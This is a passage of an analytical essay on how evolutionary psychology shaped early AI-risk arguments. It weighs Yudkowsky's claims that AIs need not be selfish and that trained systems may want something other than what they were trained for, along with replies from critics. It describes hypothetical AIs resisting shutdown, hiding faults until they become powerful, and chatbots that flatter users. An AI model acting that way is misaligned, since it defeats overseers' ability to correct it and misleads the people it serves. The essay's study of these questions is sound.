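Pinker makes this argument too, and both he and Yudkowsky use contraception and sweet food as examples. But Wright had already talked about contraception on C-SPAN in 1995, and Dawkins remarked in the notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* that we rebel against our genes in a small way whenever we use it. The word "godshatter" in Yudkowsky's title comes from Vernor Vinge's science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where it means the fragments of itself that a godlike being leaves in a human mind. Yudkowsky uses it for human wants, treating them as fragments left by natural selection's single criterion. He was reading science fiction years before he read about evolution, so the borrowing isn't surprising.

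Yudkowsky's screwdriver resembles Dennett's soft-drink machine, at least in outline. In both cases the object stays the same while its purpose depends on people.

But Dennett uses the machine to question whether human thoughts have meaning in a deeper way than a machine's states do, whereas Yudkowsky uses the screwdriver to distinguish what caused a thing to exist from what it contains. The comparison of living things with artefacts is very old, and Williams described adaptations in the language of human design in 1966, so this shared idea, too, has many earlier sources.

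Here are the matches side by side:

| Wording or example | Book author | Early AI-risk writer | Grade | Earlier source both could have used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians' grief and the !Kung | Wright | Yudkowsky, 2009 | Quotation with credit | The 1989 paper, but the words are Wright's |
| A library's way of making another library | Dennett | Hall, 2000 | Close wording, with Dennett in the bibliography | Dennett's own earlier book |
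| Propagating genes among hunter-gatherers | Wright | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Close wording without credit | The common vocabulary of the field |
| Selection as puppeteer | Wright | Yudkowsky, 2009, on his views before 1999 | Close wording without credit, but a single word | A common image, which Pinker rejected in 1997 |
| Sugar, fat and salt | Pinker | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Shared example | Dawkins; Tooby and Cosmides |
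| Contraception | Wright and Pinker | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Shared example | Dawkins |
| Genes' goals are not hidden motives | Pinker | Yudkowsky, 2009 | Shared idea only | Tooby and Cosmides |
| An object's purpose depends on its user | Dennett | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Shared idea only | Long-standing comparisons with artefacts |
| A mind need not want to survive | Pinker | Yudkowsky, 1996 | Shared idea only | Yudkowsky wrote first |

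### Bostrom, Omohundro and the remaining phrases

Almost all these matches involve Yudkowsky. It is still unclear whether Bostrom's papers of 2002 to 2008, or Omohundro's of 2007 and 2008, reuse wording from the four books. The most promising place to look is Bostrom's 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, where he asks whether things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love and art, would survive if pursuing them no longer helped people compete. To ask this, he must already have understood that people want these things for reasons other than reproduction. But he could have learned that from several of the books or from most of the technical literature, so only distinctive wording would help to identify his source.

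Omohundro drew less on evolutionary psychology. He derived a machine's likely drives, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, mainly from the economic theory of rational choice, which he applied to any agent with goals, evolved or not.

Whether Dennett's sleeping owner and Ridley's phrases reappear in early AI-risk writing is also an open question, and a match would prove less than one might hope. Someone who retold the story of the robot and the capsule would almost certainly have got it from Dennett, directly or at second hand, because nobody else is likely to have invented the same four-hundred-year sleep. But Dennett had already published it in 1988, so the retelling wouldn't show that its author had read *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

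Ridley's best-known phrase, the Red Queen, has the same drawback. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name from Lewis Carroll in 1973, twenty years before Ridley's book, to describe species that must keep evolving just to avoid extinction, and biologists had used it for such contests ever since. Ridley's example of a woman who prospers because she is sincerely honest would be somewhat better evidence, but he took the argument from Robert Frank, whom an AI writer interested in economics might well have read directly.

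## Whether the idea supports what AI writers used it to argue

Wright, Pinker, Dennett and Ridley were writing about people. AI writers applied the difference between genes' goals and people's goals to machines, and drew two conclusions. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that an AI need not be selfish, because selfishness comes from evolution and not from intelligence. Later he argued that an AI may not want what its makers train it to want, because people don't want what selection favoured. He offered the first argument mostly as reassurance and the second as a warning, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

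### Why an AI need not be selfish

The selfishness argument comes from *Creating Friendly AI*, in a section called "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows:

1. People's goals centre on themselves because selection has always acted mainly on competing individuals.
2. A mind has self-centred goals only if something has put them there.
3. Selection doesn't build AIs, and programmers have no need to put self-centred goals into them.
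4. So an AI can be very intelligent without being selfish.

On Yudkowsky's account, human instincts share a structure with a variable "I" that each person fills in with his or her own name. An AI's goals needn't contain that variable. If you asked a young Friendly AI about its own welfare, it would answer "The welfare of what?" A more mature one would understand the question but be no more persuaded by it. Yudkowsky insists that this AI never had personal interests, so it isn't a saint who has given them up for the common good.

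Yudkowsky argues that a mind with goals need not value itself for its own sake, even though it needs itself to reach them. He points out that many of his own plans depend on his computer, but he doesn't value the computer that way. He adds that if self-concern came automatically from having goals, an AI would care about its goal system, the part that does the wanting, rather than the whole machine. People care about the whole person, which is what reproduces.

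His longest example is a punch on the nose. A man who is punched feels the urge to hit back before he has thought about it. Hitting back is useful because people are less likely to hit someone they expect to retaliate. As far as anyone knows, genes can't store abstract knowledge like that, so the man has an instinct instead. An AI might work out the reason for itself, and would then hit back only when doing so served its other goals.

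Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought the AI would save time by turning this reasoning into an instinct. He answers that human brains need instincts because neurons are slow, at about 200 steps a second, while a processor running at two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning each time. Skipping it would make the AI perhaps 1 per cent faster, or only 0.01 per cent, but the AI would then sometimes hit back even when that damaged all its other goals.

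The argument relies on little biology, and critics of evolutionary psychology could accept most of it. Pinker had reached a similar conclusion in his 1997 passage about robots. But the argument is less reassuring than it looks, because even in 2001 Yudkowsky allowed that an AI would protect itself, or do other useful things, when this served its goals. Its behavior would therefore depend on what those goals are.

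He returned to the subject in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he first published in 2022. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of his Singularity Institute.) He says there that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would resist being switched off even if it didn't care about itself. The selfishness argument therefore removes one reason to fear an AI, but it reassures only people who can choose what the AI wants, and the training argument gives reason to doubt that they can.

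Developers also build AIs differently now. In 2001 Yudkowsky could say that complicated instincts don't appear by themselves in source code, but today's chatbots start by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of self-interest.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, make a related point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a system needn't get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, or be friendly to imitate friendly people. Likewise, it shouldn't need to be selfish to imitate selfish people. But developers then use the predictor as an assistant, and a system that imitates selfish people well may act selfishly, whatever it wants.

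Competition could also make AIs selfish. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines an argument by the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects AIs to evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. If he is right, step 3 of the selfishness argument fails. Companies do copy and modify the models that sell best, but this is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and breeders have made dogs much less aggressive than wolves. Hendrycks's worry is more serious for programs that could spread without anyone choosing them.

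### Why an AI may not want what its makers train it to want

When Yudkowsky told the story of the blob in 2001, he contrasted selection, which can't plan ahead, with programmers, who can. That made sense if programmers were going to write an AI's goals themselves, but they now mostly train AIs instead. A modern system contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the system's output is from what they want, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The trained system performs well, but nobody has decided what any parameter should do.

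*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, concludes that the role people now play in making AIs is "that of natural selection", not an engineer's. If so, most of the advantage that Yudkowsky attributed to programmers in 2001 is gone. The comparison with evolution once reassured him but now alarms him, largely because people now make AIs differently.

The training argument has these steps:

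1. For as long as there has been life, selection has favoured genes that spread.
2. The people it produced want other things, and when they could have sex without children, many chose to.
3. Training resembles selection in that it changes what is inside a system only according to how well the system performs.
4. So a system can perform well throughout its training and still want something other than what its makers trained it for, and this may show only when its circumstances change.

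In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", and that optimizing for even a very simple standard "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". He says this happened in the only case we know about, and he thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect it again.

One of those reasons concerns how beliefs and wants are corrected. Suppose a hunter believes the herd goes north in autumn when it actually goes south. He comes home hungry, and eventually he either changes his belief or starves. Another hunter wants sex but doesn't care about having descendants. As long as sex reliably leads to children, he has as many as a man who wants them, so nothing corrects him. In Yudkowsky's words, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but a want that happens to give the right results gets no such correction. He concludes that a system's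 abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. People can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, but they still don't want to maximize their fitness.

He also argues that the gap between people's goals and their genes' goals opens late. By his rough figures, people had already spent 40,000 years of a 50,000-year rise spreading across the world when they began farming, and even farming didn't immediately separate what people wanted from what served their genes. Contraception and other inventions then came too quickly for natural selection to respond. If AIs follow the same course, a system could behave well for a long time and stop doing so just as it becomes powerful.

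The 2025 book makes this case in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Yudkowsky and Soares write that training would shape an AI's eventual wants in ways that are "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance" and perhaps impossible to predict even in theory. Most of their examples involve food. Human ancestors needed energy, so people evolved a taste for sweet things, and then chemists made sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. An alien who knew that humans needed fat, sugar and salt might predict that they would crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people line up for ice cream instead. Lawfare, a website on law and security, quotes the book's claim that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

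The website's own example is the squirrel, which buries nuts without any idea of winter. A squirrel could in principle bury them as part of a plan to have descendants, but it would need the concepts of winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive many winters before their brains could hold such a plan. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky had already answered the objection that an animal with no separate wish to eat would starve. He argued that an animal that wanted descendants, and knew that starving animals don't have any, would eat.

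Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "brittle proxies of proxies". They think something similar has already happened in chatbots. Developers rewarded answers that users liked, and users like flattery, so some systems flattered people even when this reinforced a user's psychosis. The example is useful because it doesn't come from biology. But it shows only that training rewarded something the developers hadn't intended, as Sims's scoring had rewarded bodies that fell over. It doesn't show that the systems wanted to flatter anyone.

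### Tim Tyler and Deep Blue

Tim Tyler, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, objected that people maximize the fitness they expect, as Deep Blue maximized the value of its position. He thought the term "adaptation-executer" confused how organisms behave with why they behave that way. He pointed out that Deep Blue could also misjudge a position and lose, and still be a maximizer.

Tyler thought people look much like fitness-maximizers anyway, and pointed to how a man reacts when someone steals his girlfriend or threatens his son. Contraception needn't count against this, since parents who have fewer children can give each of them more. He also distrusted what people say about their own motives, calling consciousness part of the brain's PR department, much as Wright had called it a press agent.

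Other readers replied that a kick hurts, and that the pain explains the reaction without reference to fitness. They also cited suicides and the example of Dawkins, who had one child although a man of his standing could presumably have had many more.

For AI, it matters whether correcting people's expectations would change their behaviour. People who read good books on evolution carry on as before. If they wanted fitness and only had outdated beliefs about how to get it, the books would change what they did, and men would rush to donate to sperm banks. So people differ from their genes in what they want, and not just in what they believe. An AI that misunderstood its makers' wishes would be much less worrying than one that understood them and wanted something else, because the makers could correct a misunderstanding by explaining what they wanted.

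Tyler was right that "how" and "why" explanations are compatible, but the training argument depends on the "how". Knowing why a mechanism exists isn't enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, which is what developers need to do with an AI.

### Sotala on evolutionary stories

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk and a regular on LessWrong, thought people there trusted evolutionary explanations far too much. He wrote *Problems in evolutionary psychology* (Sotala, 2010) mainly to warn amateurs, as he thought professional researchers already knew most of its points.

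His best example is about self-deception. People avoid unpleasant thoughts about themselves, and an amateur might suggest that this evolved because those who don't know their own faults can deceive others about them. But animals already had mechanisms for avoiding unpleasant things. Perhaps people avoid such thoughts for the same reason they keep their fingers off hot stoves, and nothing further needed to evolve. Showing that a trait would have been useful also doesn't show that it evolved, because the right mutations had to occur and each step on the way had to help.

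Sotala distinguishes explaining a known fact about people from predicting an unknown one. Explanations of known facts are too easy to make up, and behaviour leaves few fossils to check them against. Predictions are more useful because ordinary experiments can test them. When one commenter asked for a paper that did this properly, another suggested the study of parental grief that Yudkowsky had taken from Wright's book.

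These cautions hardly affect the claim that people want things other than copies of their genes, because anyone can check that claim today. Self-deceivers don't want gene copies, whether self-deception evolved to help people lie or from the fear of pain. The cautions do apply to more detailed claims about why people have the feelings they have.

Sotala later made a more basic objection, that fitness measures selection and is not its target. Suppose wolves in a cold country evolve thick fur, while wolves in a hot one evolve thin fur. Biologists use fitness to measure how well each kind of fur does. Selection in the cold country favours thick fur, and fitness is not a second thing it favours. On this view, evolution favoured traits such as a liking for sweetness and an interest in sex, and people got them. It never tried to make people want fitness, so it didn't fail to do so.

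The objection is a good one against the phrase "very simple loss function", which *AGI Ruin* applies to evolution. Evolution had no single formula, and what selection favoured kept changing with the surroundings. But the objection barely weakens the sucralose example. Selection favoured a liking for sweetness because of what sweet things then contained, and people still like sweetness when those contents are missing. Also, unlike evolution, developers actually want something, so a system that has learned only what they rewarded may still disappoint them.

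*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and says that people are fairly well aligned with the spread of their genes. It argues that evolution favors passing on traits, not making more of a particular molecule. Otherwise animals would benefit from filling their cells with spare DNA, which would take few resources, yet they don't do this. Most people, it says, want there to be future people much like themselves. The essay also suggests that our other interests gave us industry and a huge population, which a species obsessed with breeding might never have achieved. A commenter doubted that anyone could measure how aligned people are. He thought that we have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than we could, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

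### Pope and Byrnes on the differences between training and evolution

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made one of the best-known criticisms of the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution had no chance to correct people for wanting it. Developers, however, can show a system the tempting thing and penalize it for taking it. He also said that today's AIs learn about human values directly from the large amount of human writing they are trained on, whereas no ancestor had any idea of inclusive fitness.

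In Pope's account, people come to like ice cream when they eat it, the brain's reward circuits respond, and they become more inclined to seek it out. He therefore advises developers not to reward bad actions. When a critic asked whether he was simply proposing to avoid the problem by using the correct reward, Pope said he didn't claim this was easy, particularly since many developers use reward functions that are themselves trained and don't know exactly what those functions reward. *AGI Ruin* raises a further difficulty. Developers can't safely train a system on the situations that matter most, in which a mistake would be fatal, so it has to behave well in them the first time.

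Evolution also shaped brains only indirectly, through genomes that build a brain which then learns for a lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts an AI's network directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares evolution to choosing an AI's basic design and leaving the rest to chance, which no developer does. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made a similar case in 2021. He expects people to write the learning procedure themselves, so he thinks we can learn little from evolution's long search for one. He prefers to compare an AI with a single human brain, which starts with some built-in rewards and learns from them.

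This comparison is closer, but it isn't necessarily reassuring. A child given sweets for reading may come to love books, or may learn to turn pages quickly. The brain's rewards shape what people want, but people can also knowingly refuse a reward. For example, someone who has never tried heroin may decide not to start because it would be too enjoyable.

Pope also rejects the argument that good behaviour will fail suddenly and late, which AI writers call a sharp left turn. On his account, people's abilities rose so abruptly because each brain had been learning for decades and then dying with nearly everything it knew. Once people could pass on a good deal through language and culture, knowledge began to accumulate. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which presents his argument, says that developers have already made this change, because they put their computing power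 into training one big model instead of discarding millions of small ones. If so, there is no untapped gain of this kind left to cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. Pope's explanation is plausible, though it doesn't rule out other causes of such a jump.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs greatly from evolution, but they think one big difference, the amount of storage space, makes things worse. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. On the website, they argue that selection had to find compact solutions. An early human needed to look like a good friend, and the most compact way to do that was to be one. Gradient descent has room for a vast number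 of separate patterns that make a system sound friendly, so there is less pressure for the system to actually be friendly.

This is ingenious, but it depends on a particular account of how friendship and honesty evolved. Ridley gave a similar account when he explained Robert Frank's view that sincere feelings benefit people because they are too hard to fake well. That account may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved, and Sotala warned against relying on explanations of that kind.

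Critics have also pointed out that developers have tools evolution lacked. The philosopher William MacAskill lists some, such as testing a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose its faults, and methods for looking inside it. Defenders of the book reply that its case doesn't rest on evolution alone. The book also argues that some faults will stay hidden until a system has thought for a long time, changed itself or built a successor, and that developers won't be able to fix faults they can't see. The book's conclusion that everyone dies depends mostly on these claims, and evolution provides little evidence for them.

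### How much evolutionary psychology the training argument needs

The training argument depends only on the weak version of the goal gap, that minds keep pursuing things that once went with reproduction even when they no longer do. The argument would still hold if Tooby and Cosmides were wrong and people did want to reproduce, as one goal among many, because a machine that had its makers' goal as one among many could still be dangerous. Nor does the argument depend on whether the mind has hundreds of specialized mechanisms, or whether they evolved on the savannah.

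A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argued that adjusting a complicated system until it scores well doesn't teach you how it does so, and that you can't be confident about what it will do in new situations without studying it further. This version of the argument doesn't mention evolution, which he called one piece of evidence for it, perhaps the central one. Lenat's and Sims's programs also show part of it. Evolution adds a case in which the products are intelligent and can tell us what they want.

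Human evolution is only one case, which Yudkowsky calls "our one data point". It shows that a gap between goals can arise, but not how often one will. One way to judge how far the case carries over to AI is to ask which of the reasons people's goals differ from their genes' goals also apply to training.

| Why people's goals differ from their genes' goals | Whether it applies to training an AI |
|---|---|
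| Selection can't foresee new conditions | Partly. Developers can foresee some of them and test for them |
| No sense organ detects how an act will affect gene copies | Partly. Developers can score an act at once, but they score how it looks to them |
| No ancestor had the concept of fitness | Hardly. An AI that has read human writing has some grasp of what people want |
| A cue can lose its connection with the result after selection has done its work | Yes. Nobody can train a system on every condition it will meet |

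The evolutionary case gives good grounds for expecting some mismatch, and for expecting it to show in new conditions, but much weaker grounds for saying how large it will be. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the character Simplicia objects that developers regularly train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. That is true of tasks, at least under conditions like those in training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that evolution may have been a reasonable basis for a guess about AI in 2005, but that even poor experiments on real systems are now far better evidence.

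Evolutionary psychology also conflicts with the book's claim that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, sums up this claim as the view that knowing how a mind was selected or trained tells you little about what it will want elsewhere. Evolutionary psychologists assume it tells you a good deal. They start with the problems our ancestors faced and work out what people should want, and Wright reported the grief study because the result was almost exactly what a Darwinian would expect. If evolutionary psychologists are right, someone who knew the conditions of selection could have predicted that people would like sweet things, want sex and care about status. That person might not have thought of sucralose, but wouldn't have been surprised by it.

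Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the predictions are easy because evolutionary psychologists already know what people are like. That's a fair reply, and it resembles Sotala's complaint about explanations. But it means relying on evolutionary psychology to show that wants differ from what produced them, while doubting its account of what those wants turn out to be. Hanson's title contains another objection, that the argument proves too much. Our descendants will also grow up in conditions unlike ours and may want things we would find pointless, and most people don't regard that as a catastrophe. A reader might answer that descendants inherit our emotional makeup and an AI doesn't.

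*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* says the analogy may obscure more than it reveals, though its author admits that the analogy shaped their understanding of the book. Shaping how people understand the book is probably the analogy's main effect on general readers. The sucralose example makes it easy to imagine a machine that wants a strange substitute for what its makers intended, and readers who can imagine this clearly may overestimate how likely it is.

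### What the four authors think of the step from genes to machines

Wright has engaged with the argument most recently, discussing Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution on his podcast in October 2025. By June 2026 he was promoting his own book about AI. He takes the dangers seriously, but much of his writing about them concerns the rivalry between the United States and China, which could push both countries to move too fast. That worry doesn't depend on what goals AI systems have. He may not accept the comparison, but nothing in *The Moral Animal* gives him a reason to reject the biology.

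Dennett gave his last warnings in 2023 and died in April 2024. In a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, he attacked what he called counterfeit people, programs that pass as human. He wanted the law to treat making them like making counterfeit money, because he thought people who can't tell whom they are talking to will stop trusting one another. In an interview that year, he said people will pass on the programs that hold their attention and drop the dull ones, so programs good at manipulating us will spread without anyone intending it.

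Dennett also argued from genes to machines, but not in the way Yudkowsky did. In his story of the sleeping owner, the machine corresponds to the body and may develop goals its maker never gave it. In 2023, however, he compared programs to genes, which spread or fail to spread and need not have goals. This later warning is closer to Hendrycks's, and it applies even to quite stupid programs.

Pinker's view, set out at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), has changed little since 1997. He fully accepts the selfishness argument. He says that people have both intelligence and a drive to dominate rivals because both evolved in a competitive primate, and that fear of AI comes from confusing the two. He uses this as a reason not to worry, while Yudkowsky uses it as a starting point for working out how to build an AI safely.

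He rejects the idea that an AI might do terrible harm while pursuing a goal its makers had given it carelessly. He says engineers clever enough to build such a machine wouldn't give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine clever enough to outwit everyone wouldn't misunderstand what its makers had asked for.

Testing is a reasonable answer, and MacAskill gives it too. It works only if tests can reveal how a system will behave once it has far more power than it had during testing. Pinker's point about misunderstanding is much weaker, as his own earlier work shows. People who understand what selection favoured in them, often from reading Pinker, still use contraception. Similarly, a machine could understand its makers' wishes better than they do and still have no reason to carry them out.

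Ridley's view is the hardest to establish, since it isn't clear whether he thinks a trained machine could end up wanting something its makers didn't. *The Evolution of Everything* (2015) argues against central control on the grounds that technology, like life, develops by trial and error with nobody in charge. He could therefore accept more easily than Pinker can that training resembles selection, and still draw a hopeful conclusion from it.
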